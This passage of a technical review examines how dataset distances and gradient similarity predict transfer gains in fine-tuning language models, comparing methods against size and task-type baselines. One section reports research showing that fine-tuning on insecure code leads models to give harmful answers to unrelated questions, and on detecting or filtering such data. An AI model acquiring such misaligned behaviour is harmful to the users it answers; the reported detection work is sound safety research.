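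Free-text answers cause a further problem because they don't come in classes. If every answer is different, each one becomes its own label with a single input. The distance between two labels is then the distance between their inputs, so the transport cost of a pair becomes 2‖x − x′‖². The OTDD is therefore √2 times the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two datasets' inputs, and the answers have no effect on it.

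A researcher could instead embed each input together with its answer and compute the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings. If the label is a second coordinate, the optimal plan for the swapped datasets changes only the labels, and the distance is 1. In a real language model, the distance would depend on how far apart the two answers' embeddings are, and an encoder may place "yes" and "no" close together. As with embedding distances, a positive value wouldn't show that the two tasks conflict.

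### Transfer experiments with images and text

The original tests of OTDD used images and text. For images, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi trained a small network on one dataset of handwritten characters or clothing pictures, then retrained its upper layers on another. They compared OTDD with the relative drop in test error from training on the source first, averaged over ten seeds. Across 16 source-target pairs, the correlation was −0.59, so closer sources tended to help more. The correlation weakened when they removed the labels, the inputs or the covariances from the distance.

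Other experiments kept the target fixed and changed the source by rotating, cropping or otherwise altering its images. The correlation was −0.85 for MNIST digits transferred to USPS, another digit dataset, and −0.74 for Tiny-ImageNet photographs transferred to CIFAR-10. These results are better evidence that OTDD can rank sources, because differences between targets can't produce the correlation. But each experiment compared altered copies of a single dataset, which is easier than choosing between unrelated sources. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy also varied by less than two percentage points across the alterations. The first version of the paper mentions discarding cases where accuracy varied too much between runs.

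The text experiment is closer to fine-tuning a language model. It used seven classification datasets: AG News, DBPedia, Yahoo Answers, and two-class and five-class versions of both Yelp and Amazon reviews. OTDD was computed from BERT's sentence embeddings, and BERT was fine-tuned on the whole source dataset and then on only 100 target examples per class. Over all 42 ordered pairs, the correlation between distance and improvement was −0.59, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Many sources made BERT much worse on the target than it would have been without them.

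That p-value is about what 42 independent pairs would give, but the pairs share seven datasets, so the evidence is weaker than it suggests. The main text includes no baseline based on dataset size or task type, and either could explain some of the result:

- Four of the seven datasets are reviews with ratings, so a forecaster who knew only which datasets were reviews could have predicted that they would help each other.
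- The sources range from 120,000 examples to 3.6 million, and BERT trained on each of them for ten passes, so some sources changed it far more than others.
- The targets had between 200 and 1,400 training examples, depending on the number of classes, so some had more room to improve than others.

*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* repeated the text experiment with the same seven datasets. Exact OTDD and s-OTDD both had a Pearson correlation of 0.48 with the outcome, so each explained about 23% of its variance. Exact OTDD had a slightly higher Spearman correlation, but s-OTDD took about a tenth of the time.

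The team measured a different outcome, the gap in accuracy between a model trained on the full target dataset and one that transferred from the source. A larger gap is worse, so the expected correlation is positive. Part of the gap comes from having only 100 target examples per class, whatever the source, and the size of that part varies between targets. A distance could therefore correlate with the gap without correctly ranking the sources for any one target.

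On the handwritten characters and clothing pictures, the correlation for s-OTDD was about 0.4, close to those for the exact and Gaussian versions of OTDD. The experiments show that s-OTDD can substitute for OTDD and takes less computation. They included other optimal transport distances but no simple baselines such as dataset size or task type, so they do not show whether either distance predicts transfer better than these baselines.

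### Choosing warm-up data with GOT-D

*Get More for Less* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport to select text for a warm-up stage before fine-tuning on a small target dataset. Its method, GOT-D, accounts for what the model has already learned. For example, if the pretraining data is 99% about cats and 1% about dogs, and the target dataset is half of each, matching the target would select equal amounts of text about cats and dogs. GOT-D would select only text about dogs, because the model has already learned about cats.

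GOT-D computes the optimal transport distance between a large pool of text, which stands in for the pretraining data, and the target. This computation also gives, for each text in the pool, the rate at which the distance would change if that text had slightly more weight. GOT-D selects the texts that would reduce the distance fastest. The method takes a few minutes on a GPU for millions of texts.

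In theory, a model's average loss on two datasets differs by at most k times the optimal transport distance between them, where k limits how quickly the loss can change from one example to another. If k is large, this bound allows large differences in loss, so a small distance doesn't guarantee good performance.

Kang and colleagues tested GOT-D in three settings. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 selected texts to make it less toxic, and gave BERT a warm-up before training it on eight field-specific tasks or on GLUE. The table shows the probability that at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic, and BERT's average scores. The GLUE column is for at most 5,000 training examples per task, and a dash means the comparison wasn't part of that setting.

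| Warm-up text | GPT-2 toxicity (lower is better) | Eight field-specific tasks | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 82.70 | 75.30 |
| Random | 0.58 | 82.81 | – |
| Lowest toxicity scores | 0.44 | – | – |
| Matching word-pair frequencies (DSIR) | 0.63 | 82.98 | 78.15 |
| Text from the target's field | – | 83.11 | – |
| Nearest neighbours of the target | – | – | 78.32 |
| GOT-D | 0.28 | 83.83 | 78.43 |

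The toxicity result is the strongest. GOT-D did much better than random selection, and better than choosing the texts that a toxicity classifier scored lowest. GPT-2's average accuracy on other tasks fell from 42.2% to 40.8%.

The BERT results are much less convincing. On the field-specific tasks, GOT-D led the next best method by 0.72 points, less than the spread reported for either method (1.13 and 1.54). More than half of its gain over no warm-up came from a single task, ACL-ARC, where the model without warm-up varied by about 6 points between seeds. On GLUE, any of the warm-ups gave almost all of the gain. GOT-D improved the average by 3.13 points, and DSIR, which uses only word-pair frequencies, improved it by 2.85. There was no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of that gain required data selection.

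These experiments test a rule for choosing texts, so they don't show whether the distance between two whole datasets predicts the transfer gain between them.

### Does shrinking the distance improve transfer?

If a small distance causes good transfer, reducing the distance should improve it. ORCA (Shen et al., 2023) uses this idea to adapt pretrained models to other kinds of data, such as heart recordings or DNA sequences. It first trains a small input module, the embedder, to minimise the OTDD between the new data and a familiar proxy dataset, and then fine-tunes the whole model. Shen and colleagues reported that accuracy rose as the distance fell.

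García-de-Herreros, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *What explains the success of cross-modal fine-tuning with ORCA?*, tested this on six datasets and included the right baseline, fine-tuning without the distance-minimising stage. The stage made no difference on the three datasets arranged as grids, such as images. On the three sequence datasets, some training of the embedder in this stage helped. Training it for longer could make results worse on four of the six datasets.

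The choice of proxy dataset didn't matter either. For the grids, replacing the usual proxy, CIFAR-10, with images of random noise in random classes didn't change performance. For the sequences, random vectors worked as well as features from real English text. By contrast, freezing the pretrained model instead of fine-tuning it greatly reduced performance. On a dataset of satellite measurements, a randomly initialised model did as well as a pretrained one, so there was no transfer for a distance to explain.

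This is good evidence that lowering the OTDD doesn't by itself improve transfer. OTDD could still rank natural datasets correctly, because an embedder can reduce the distance in ways unrelated to what makes a source useful. The experiments also used no text targets, and García-de-Herreros and colleagues caution against generalising beyond their six datasets and few models.

### Weighting adapters by distance

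Arabpour, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Kratsios (2025), in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Without GPUs*, used distances to build an adapter for a new dataset without training one. They started with 502 English datasets, each with a LoRA adapter already trained for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They compute the distance ρₖ from the new dataset to each dataset k in the collection and average the existing adapters with the weights

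wₖ = exp(−ρₖ) / Σ exp(−ρᵢ)

so adapters from closer datasets count more. They treat each dataset as a distribution over inputs and outputs together, without label groups. They also tried normalising the distances first, and passing them through a small neural network. The table shows the average Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers from 0 to 1.

| Weights from | Wasserstein | KL | JS | MMD |
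|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distances | 0.426 | 0.501 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Normalised distances | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.497 |
| Neural network | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.484 | 0.493 |

The unmodified model scored 0.192, and adapters trained on a GPU for each dataset scored 0.746. All the distances therefore gave a large improvement over no adapter, but Wasserstein had no advantage over the others and was the worst when the distances were used directly. The standard deviation across datasets was about 0.27, so each average has a standard error of about 0.012, and many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The best score may also be inflated because it is the highest of twelve combinations.

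The main results don't include a comparison with an equal average of all the adapters. This matters because the formula can produce almost equal weights. JS divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so if the formula uses the raw distances, no adapter can have more than twice the weight of any other. The score with raw JS distances was still 0.486. An equal average might do about as well. If so, most of the improvement would come from having many adapters for similar kinds of task, and very little from knowing which datasets are close.

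## How much the measures change with the model, the layer and the sample

The measured distance between two datasets depends partly on which model and layer supply the vectors and which examples a researcher samples. If a different choice changes the ranking of candidate source datasets, a developer can't rely on that ranking.

Changing the model can also change the transfer itself, because the new model may benefit from different sources. If a distance then ranks the sources differently, it might reflect a real change in transfer. How much a distance should change depends on how much transfer changes.

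### How much transfer itself changes

*What to Pre-Train on?* gives the most direct comparison of two models. It trained adapters (small sets of new weights inside a frozen model) on 42 sources and then on 11 targets, using both BERT and RoBERTa. The two models' scores correlated at 0.94 across all settings but at only 0.68 on average within a single target. Only the correlation within a target matters for choosing a source. Some of the disagreement is seed noise, because the scores average only five runs for RoBERTa and three for BERT.

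A distance computed without using BERT or RoBERTa ranks the sources identically for both models. If two rankings correlate at 0.68, a third ranking can correlate with both at up to √((1 + 0.68)/2), or about 0.92. A distance that ignores the model could therefore still rank sources well for both BERT and RoBERTa, despite the differences between them.

Results also agree fairly well between models of different sizes from the same family. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search for good training subsets with Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on some of the same subsets, the two models' rankings of those subsets correlated at 0.82. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models with 80 million and 760 million parameters. After training on the same collections of web text or books,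 their losses on other datasets were almost linearly related. The effects of data sources were less consistent across the ten base models that Harada and colleagues compared.

Transfer also changes with the target's training data, even when the model stays the same. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* tests image models fine-tuned on a breast ultrasound dataset, using either all 546 training images or one of two random 5% samples of about 27 images. A source dataset of blood cell images ranked 3rd, 6th or 10th, depending on which training set was used. The random seed has a similar effect on small text targets. Lin and colleagues found that the best source for CB, an entailment task with 250 training examples, was QNLI with one seed, RACE with another, and a tie between RACE and CxC with a third.

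### Changing the model that computes the distance

The choice of encoder has little effect on how well sentence-embedding distance ranks sources. *What to Pre-Train on?* compared six encoders, built from small, medium and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on the RoBERTa transfer results. NDCG ranged from 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.47 for random rankings. Two encoders could score equally well and still recommend different sources, because NDCG measures the quality of each ranking.

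Fisher embeddings were much more sensitive to the choice of model. With BERT, TaskEmb had an average NDCG of 0.75 and a regret@1 of 3.5%. With RoBERTa, its NDCG fell to 0.63 and its regret@1 rose to 18.2%, worse than the 14.1% for random picks. Sentence embeddings had an NDCG of 0.75 with both models, so good sources were still predictable with RoBERTa and the problem lay mostly with TaskEmb. In plots, BERT's embeddings were close to those of related tasks, while RoBERTa's were spread much further apart.

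Results from gradient similarity can even reverse when the model changes. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, so they collected such answers from a Qwen model (32 billion parameters) and a Mistral model (24 billion) fine-tuned on the insecure code. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of the harmful answers. The table gives the AUC for separating insecure from secure examples using these scores.

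| Model that supplies the gradients | Harmful answers from Qwen | Harmful answers from Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen after insecure-code training | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral after insecure-code training | 0.832 | 0.865 |
| Qwen before it | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Mistral before it | 0.502 | 0.431 |

With Mistral's harmful answers as the target, Mistral's gradients gave an AUC of 0.865 and Qwen's gave 0.247 on the same 12,000 examples. Qwen's gradients usually placed the secure code closer to the harmful answers than they placed the insecure code. Before insecure-code training, the two models gave AUCs between 0.431 and 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer who wants a forecast has only the model before training, where this signal was almost absent.

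Larger models didn't reliably give a higher AUC. Among untrained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

Evidence is mixed on whether one model's gradients can choose data for another:

- Su and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples that they had selected with Qwen3-4B's gradients. It solved 39.7% of the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 42.7% after training on a random selection. This was a single seed.
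- Liu and colleagues selected data with Qwen1.5-1.8B and found that it also helped larger Qwen models, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3-8B.
- *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that influence rankings from OLMo2-1B had stronger effects on some models than those models' own rankings, and weaker effects on others.

Liu and colleagues' method uses no target, which may be why its choices carried over to other models. A ranking that depends on how a source and a target interact inside one model can change in more ways when the model changes. Reddy and colleagues also had success across models when they used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to filter out data that weakens safety.

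### Changing the layer

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers usually compare layers by relative depth, such as halfway through the network. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) checks whether the same texts are nearest neighbours in two models, and finds the strongest matches between layers at similar relative depths. A researcher who chose the halfway layer in one model can therefore reasonably start there in another.

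Within a single model, however, the choice of layer can change how datasets compare. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how tree-like each dataset's hidden states are across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the datasets start at different values, with TruthfulQA at 0.310, well below MATH500 and HumanEval. The values plateau through the middle layers, and the datasets separate again in the final layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in the cosine similarity between hidden states for related inputs, which varied in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and fell at the end. Two datasets that look alike halfway through a model may therefore look different at its last layer, which TextEmb uses. Neither study tested which layer best predicts transfer.

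The results also depend on which part of a layer is used. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) measured how well word similarities inside language models matched human judgements. The pattern across layers differed between models. The hidden states passed from layer to layer gave the smoothest results, while the outputs of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, varied most.

Reddy and colleagues compared the speed and quality of gradient-based scores on a maths benchmark. They scored each test question by the cosine similarity between its gradient and that of the nearest training example, then checked whether this score predicted which questions the model would newly answer correctly after training. Using the last four blocks of layers gave an AUC of 0.684, with a reported speedup of 91.5% over the base version. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight gained little over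 four. The size of the random projection barely affected the AUC. Cutting examples short worked on this benchmark, but they rejected it as unlikely to work for longer documents. Smaller models lost too much quality. The best number of blocks could easily differ elsewhere, since the gap between two and four is only 0.034 on one benchmark.

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, looked for layers that are insensitive to wording. They wrote five versions of each target example that differed slightly in wording or format but not in content, and used LESS to select the best 5% of a training pool for each version. They measured agreement with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of examples in both selections by the number in either. The similarity averaged 48% on Llama 2 7B, so two selections shared roughly 65% of their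 examples. It was 13% for GSM8K on Qwen3-4B, which means about 23% were shared.

As a remedy, they computed gradients at a single layer. They chose the layer by adding two standardised quantities, the average size of the update and a penalty for how much the update changes with the wording. The chosen layers were between 12 and 16 of Llama's 32, and between 18 and 23 of Qwen's 36. Changing the random seed did not change the layer chosen for any task on Qwen, and changed it only slightly for one task on Llama. Average agreement rose from 48% to 56% on Llama and from 40% to 47% on Qwen, and the trained models did slightly better on average.

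Gu and colleagues chose the middle layers because they gave more consistent selections, while Reddy and colleagues chose the last blocks to save time. Neither result establishes one best layer for predicting transfer.

The choice of layer may affect rankings of whole datasets much less than rankings of individual examples. Zhang and colleagues ranked 10 to 14 candidate teacher models by the gradients that their written answers produced in a student model. Rankings from the output layer alone correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with rankings from the full gradients, and the same teacher always ranked first in both. The two kinds of gradient agreed only moderately on individual training examples.

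### Repeating the training run

Some measures, such as TaskEmb, require a training run to compute, so they can change with the seed. Sileo and Moens (2021), in *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, tested this with MetaEval, a collection of 101 text classification tasks. They trained one RoBERTa model on all the tasks together, with a shared adapter whose behaviour depended on a learned embedding of 32 numbers for each task.

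In a test of stability within a run, every task had three embeddings with different random starting values, and one of the three, chosen at random, was trained at each step. An embedding's ten nearest neighbours included another embedding of the same task 62.0% of the time for grammar tasks and 30.0% for factuality tasks, compared with 1.0% for random positions.

Agreement between separate runs was much lower. Sileo and Moens listed each task's ten nearest other tasks in two runs and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two lists. It ranged from 26.3% for emotion tasks, or about four shared neighbours out of ten, to 10.2% for tasks outside their named categories, or about two. Two random lists would share about one. Someone who chose a source task from these lists would mostly get different suggestions from the next run.

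This result applies to learned embeddings. An embedding distance from a fixed pretrained model doesn't change with a training seed.

The quality of the rankings also depends on how long the task representations are trained. Lin and colleagues represented each task by soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed in front of the input to a frozen T5 model. Their three ways of comparing these prompts all ranked sources better after longer training. The best reached an NDCG of 82.5 after 20,000 of the 30,000 steps, compared with 77.9 for random rankings.

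### Changing the sample

Embedding distances can work with small samples. When *What to Pre-Train on?* cut the target data from 1,000 examples to 10, the NDCG of sentence-embedding distance fell only from 74.9% to 73%, though some other embedding methods got substantially worse.

Measures that use the target's labels can be much less stable. The medical imaging team also applied seven prediction methods to random 5% samples of the breast ultrasound data. Across five samples, LogME ranked the blood cell dataset anywhere from the best source to the worst. LEEP was the steadiest method on small targets, but it still ranked one source first or fifth depending on the sample.

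Agostinelli and colleagues measured how much each choice in the set-up of their image-model experiments affected the ranking of prediction methods. They compared pairs of experiments that differed in one choice and correlated the two rankings, so a correlation of 1 would mean that the choice made no difference. For choosing source datasets in an image-labelling task, the average correlation was 0.23 when they changed the target, 0.53 when they changed the score, and 0.60 when they changed the pool of sources. For choosing between network architectures, the averages for the same three changes were 0.62, 0.69 and 0.80.

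One study found that the way researchers divide a dataset into targets can decide how well a method scores. The researchers made 100 smaller targets from each of four image datasets and tested how well each method ranked them by accuracy after transfer. When the targets contained between 2% and 100% of the original classes, LogME's average rank correlation was −0.78, while counting the classes scored 0.87, close to the best method's 0.90. When every target contained half the classes, LogME scored 0.46, and counting classes could no longer rank the targets because those from the same dataset all had the same number.

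### A routine for checking stability

A developer can check the stability of a distance before running any transfer experiments:

1. Choose a reference setting, meaning one model, one layer, one pooling method and one sample. The model should be the one to be fine-tuned.
2. Draw five random samples from every dataset, for example 1,000 texts each.
3. Compute the distances with the reference model and with a model from another family, at the layers 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through. With two models, three layers and five samples, this makes 30 settings.
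4. For each target, rank the sources in every setting.
5. Change one choice at a time and compute the Spearman correlation with the reference ranking. Report the median and the lowest value separately for samples, layers and models.
6. Report how often the top picks stay the same, since those are the sources a developer would use.

One pass through a model gives the hidden states at every layer, so comparing embedding distances at three layers takes almost no extra computation. Gradient-based measures also need to be recalculated after a short warm-up run, because their rankings can depend on the checkpoint.

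The invented ranks below show how to read the results for one target with five sources. For n sources, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a source's two ranks.

| Source | Reference | New sample | New layer | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
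| Correlation with reference | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Here changing the sample has little effect on the ranking, and changing the layer only swaps closely ranked sources. Changing the model moves the best source, A, to fourth place, so a developer who trained on the top two would choose B and C instead of A and B. Five sources are too few for firm conclusions, because two unrelated rankings of five reach a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. Repeating the check over several targets makes the conclusions firmer.

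If the correlation between samples is low, the developer needs more examples. If the correlation between layers is low, the developer has no reason to trust any one layer until it has predicted measured gains on some targets. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) shows how to report a check across layers. The team fixed the layer at 75% depth in advance, then repeated the analysis at five depths with 2,000 random resamples each. The direction of the results differed between models, and every 95% interval included zero, so they reported no common pattern.

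If a distance gives different rankings with different models, the developer should compare that disagreement with how much the measured transfer gains change between the same models. If the distance's rankings from BERT and RoBERTa correlate at 0.4 but the transfer gains correlate at 0.68, the distance changes more than transfer does, and part of its change is an artefact of how the researcher computed it.

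High agreement shows only that a ranking is repeatable. For example, the embedding distance between the inputs of the two datasets with swapped labels is perfectly stable, but it predicts the wrong outcome.

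## Predicting which source dataset will help a target task

A ranking that stays the same across samples and layers is useful only if it puts helpful sources near the top. Researchers usually test this by comparing each method's ranking of the sources with the actual ranking from a transfer matrix.

The largest of these comparisons date from 2020 to 2024 and used BERT, RoBERTa or T5-base, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. They are outdated, since developers now mostly fine-tune models with billions of parameters, but they included baselines that most newer tests lack.

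### Distances against dataset size

Vu and colleagues divided their 33 tasks into three classes of eleven: text classification, question answering, and sequence labelling, where the model tags each word. For every source-target pair, they fine-tuned BERT on the source and then on the target in three data regimes. They kept all the examples in both datasets in the first regime, cut the target to 1,000 examples in the second, and cut both to 1,000 in the third.

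"Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks" compares TextEmb and TaskEmb with two baselines that don't use any information about the target task. One ranks sources by their number of training examples. The other fine-tunes BERT on each source for 10,000 steps and ranks the sources by the slope of the loss curve at several points during training.

Each cell in the table gives the average rank a method gave the best source (lower is better), followed by the NDCG. The methods rank the ten other datasets in the target's class, so a random order would put the best source at rank 5.5 on average.

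| Data regime and target class | Source size | Learning-curve slope | TextEmb | TaskEmb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full source, full target: classification | 3.6 / 80.4 | 5.5 / 68.6 | 5.2 / 76.4 | 2.8 / 82.3 |
| Full source, full target: question answering | 3.2 / 84.4 | 8.3 / 64.8 | 4.1 / 81.1 | 3.2 / 84.5 |
| Full source, full target: sequence labelling | 7.9 / 90.5 | 5.6 / 92.6 | 3.7 / 95.0 | 3.4 / 95.7 |
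| Full source, small target: classification | 3.8 / 62.9 | 6.4 / 45.2 | 3.5 / 60.3 | 3.4 / 68.2 |
| Full source, small target: question answering | 2.3 / 77.0 | 8.2 / 49.1 | 2.7 / 77.6 | 2.5 / 78.0 |
| Full source, small target: sequence labelling | 4.3 / 63.2 | 8.0 / 40.7 | 3.9 / 65.1 | 2.7 / 80.5 |
| Small source, small target: classification | – | 5.9 / 50.8 | 4.8 / 61.4 | 4.2 / 62.6 |
| Small source, small target: question answering | – | 6.8 / 53.4 | 4.1 / 65.6 | 3.6 / 67.1 |
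| Small source, small target: sequence labelling | – | 7.0 / 53.2 | 5.0 / 67.2 | 2.5 / 82.1 |

TaskEmb had the highest NDCG in every row, but its margin over source size ranged from 0.1 to 17.3 points. The margin was smallest for question answering, where the large SQuAD-2 dataset was almost always the best source for small targets. It was largest for sequence labelling, where all the datasets are fairly small (9,000 to 43,000 examples) and size is a weak guide to which source will help. TextEmb did worse than size on classification in both regimes where the two were compared. Ranking sources by learning-curve slope was usually worse than ordering them at random.

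The distances look much stronger when the candidates are all 32 other datasets. For small question-answering targets, ranking sources by size had an NDCG of 40.2 and put the best source at position 13.6 on average, compared with 79.0 and 4.0 for TaskEmb. The largest datasets in the pool are entailment datasets, which make poor sources for question answering. But a developer can exclude those without a distance measure, and would have lost little by considering only question-answering sources. The best question-answering source raised these targets' scores by 63.3% on average, while the best source from either other class raised them by less than 40%. Among question-answering sources, TaskEmb led size by one point of NDCG.

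Both embeddings failed to predict some useful sources. STS-B, a small dataset about how similar two sentences are, was the best source for six of the eleven classification targets when every source had at most 1,000 examples. DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, gained most from sequence-labelling sources when data was scarce. Vu and colleagues suggest that a source's complexity may matter as well as its similarity to the target.

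### How much of the advantage is task type

*What to Pre-Train on?* directly measured how much task type helps in choosing a source. It ranked 42 sources for 11 targets, each with at most 1,000 training examples. In this setting, the worst sources cut a target's score by up to 60%. The paper scored each method's ranking, then scored it again after moving all sources of the target's task type to the top. Each cell below gives regret@1, then regret@3, in percent.

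| Ranking method | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, same type first | BERT | BERT, same type first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.1 / 7.7 | 6.7 / 3.1 | 12.1 / 7.5 | 6.8 / 3.6 |
| Source size | 15.6 / 12.9 | 5.2 / 2.7 | 15.2 / 12.0 | 6.7 / 2.8 |
| Sentence embeddings | 4.5 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 3.1 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 0.5 |
| TextEmb | 4.9 / 3.3 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 1.1 |
| TaskEmb | 18.2 / 5.8 | 5.2 / 1.2 | 3.5 / 1.8 | 2.8 / 0.5 |

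The published RoBERTa scores imply a regret of 15.3% for skipping the source dataset, so picking the largest source was no better than not transferring. Ranking sources by size gives the same order for every target, and its regret figures match those of always picking ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset built from news articles.

With RoBERTa, choosing sources by sentence embeddings gave a regret@1 11 points lower than choosing them by size. When both methods ranked sources of the right type first, the gap shrank to 3.6 points, and with BERT it shrank from 12.1 points to 5.5. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from recognising the type of task. With RoBERTa, choosing by type and size alone gave a regret@1 of 5.2%, close to the 4.5% for sentence embeddings without type information.

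The remaining advantage of sentence embeddings over size came from the four classification targets. On those targets with RoBERTa, ranking by type and then size had a regret@1 of 10.8%, compared with 0.3% for type and then sentence embeddings. On the two question-answering targets, size had a regret@1 of 0% and sentence embeddings 7.8%. Vu and colleagues also found size hard to beat for question answering.

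None of these rows uses the source's average effect, which is usually the hardest baseline to beat, but it can be calculated from the published RoBERTa scores. Picking the source for each target by its average score on the other ten targets gives a regret@1 of 10.8%, so a single ranking for all targets does poorly here. Averaging only over the other targets of the same type lowers the regret@1 to 1.6%, the same as for sentence embeddings with type information. For example, SQuAD 2.0 was the best source for both question-answering targets, so the scores on one identified the best source for the other.

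The embeddings would therefore not have improved the first pick for a developer who had already measured these sources on a few similar targets. They are useful to a developer who has no such measurements, because they gave equally good picks without any transfer runs. These comparisons are rough because they cover only eleven targets, two to four of each type.

The team also tested proxy models, which require a model already fine-tuned on each source. Each source model turns the target's training texts into vectors, and a simple predictor, either nearest-neighbour or linear, infers the labels from them. The better the predictions, the higher the source ranks. The team left out question answering because it doesn't reduce easily to classification.

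Averaged over the nine other targets, the linear proxy's regret@1 was 1.2% with RoBERTa and 2.1% with BERT, compared with 1.7% and 3.1% for sentence embeddings. These improvements are small given that the linear proxy runs the target through all 42 source models, while sentence embeddings need only one encoder.

Combining methods did not reliably help either. A baseline can improve a prediction only if its weight is learned, and merging the rankings from size and sentence embeddings with equal weight raised regret@1 with RoBERTa from 4.5% to 11.4%.

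### Choosing from more than 1,500 datasets

Pools of 33 or 42 sources are small compared with what is available online. Schulte and colleagues collected 1,553 datasets from Hugging Face. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on each one and then on each of eight targets, about 12,000 pairs in all. They used at most 10,000 examples from each source and 1,000 from each target. The table gives regret@5 in percent.

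| Method | Five classification targets | Three regression targets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogME on the real source models | 0.12 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Retraining only the final layer | 3.00 | 1.76 | 2.53 |
| Embedding Space Maps with LogME | 1.91 | 4.69 | 2.95 |
| Vocabulary overlap | 1.80 | 11.24 | 5.34 |
| TextEmb | 6.73 | 11.10 | 8.37 |
| TaskEmb | 13.08 | 3.02 | 9.31 |

Embedding Space Maps had a regret@5 of 2.95%, so a developer who tries its top five picks gets within about 3% of the best result in the whole pool. LogME on the real source models came within 1%.

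Vocabulary overlap, which counts the tokens two datasets share, is the closest of these methods to a simple baseline. It compares the datasets' contents without using embeddings. It beat TextEmb overall and did slightly better than Embedding Space Maps on classification. The maps did better overall because of one target, a set of online comments rated for toxicity, where vocabulary overlap's best pick was 22% worse than the best source. Without that target, the average regret@5 would be 3.4% for the maps and 3.0% for vocabulary overlap.

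The comparison had no baseline that chose sources by task type, although Schulte and colleagues note that the best sources generally shared the target's task, such as sentiment classification. Dataset size could not have helped much, since no source had more than 10,000 examples.

The pool also contained close relatives of the targets, so part of the test is a search for near-copies. For PAWS-X, a paraphrase task, the maps ranked a version of the original PAWS dataset first, and it was the best source, with a score of 87.4. But they ranked an almost identical source, the English PAWS-X data from another benchmark collection, 234th, although training on it gave 87.0.

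### What better selection is worth in points

Lin and colleagues reported both regret and the number of points a developer gains by choosing a source carefully, which regret doesn't show. They trained soft prompts for a frozen T5-base model on 13 sources and 10 targets, with three seeds. The average target score was 77.2 without any source. The table shows how much each way of choosing one source added.

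| Choice of source | Gain in points | Regret@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 | 2.89 |
| Largest | 0.52 | 2.78 |
| Closest sentence embedding | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| Closest soft prompt | 0.91 | 2.04 |

Sentence embeddings therefore added 0.20 points over choosing by size, and comparing soft prompts added 0.39. Comparing soft prompts requires training a prompt for the target as well as one for each source. Trying the top three sources and keeping the best raised the gains to 0.78 and 1.03 points, respectively.

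The regret figures imply that choosing the best source for every target would have given an average score of about 79.8, a gain of 2.6 points. The best selection method achieved about a third of that gain. The true maximum is probably lower, because the highest of 13 noisy results tends to have benefited from luck.

Luck also affects the comparison between methods. A four-point change on a single target moves the ten-target average by 0.4 points, which is the full margin between soft prompts and size. Scores on COPA, one of the smallest targets, appear to have varied by more than four points between seeds.

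Dataset size was again competitive on some kinds of task. It had a lower regret@1 than soft prompts on multiple-choice targets (1.44% compared with 1.67%) and question answering (0.88% compared with 1.02%), but soft prompts did better on classification (1.28% compared with 2.10%).

### Tests on larger models since 2025

Transfer in larger models is stable enough to be predictable in principle. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues doubled the LoRA rank from 32 to 64, the gains for individual source-target pairs at the two ranks had a correlation of 0.91. Fewer studies have tested whether dataset distance can predict these gains, and they mostly compare it with baselines other than size and task type.

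Harada and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They fine-tuned base models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, then measured the change on 12 benchmarks without any further training. Perplexity predicted the gains better than embedding similarity did, and source size can't explain the difference because it was the same for every dataset.

Perplexity doesn't depend on the target, so it can't show which benchmark each source will help. Some of the gains depended on the pairing of source and benchmark. Maths datasets helped most on maths benchmarks, and FLAN lowered scores elsewhere but not on Natural Questions, whose questions are also part of FLAN. A distance between source and target could in principle capture this. The study evaluated each predictor separately, so it doesn't show how much embedding similarity would add to a forecast that already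 used perplexity.

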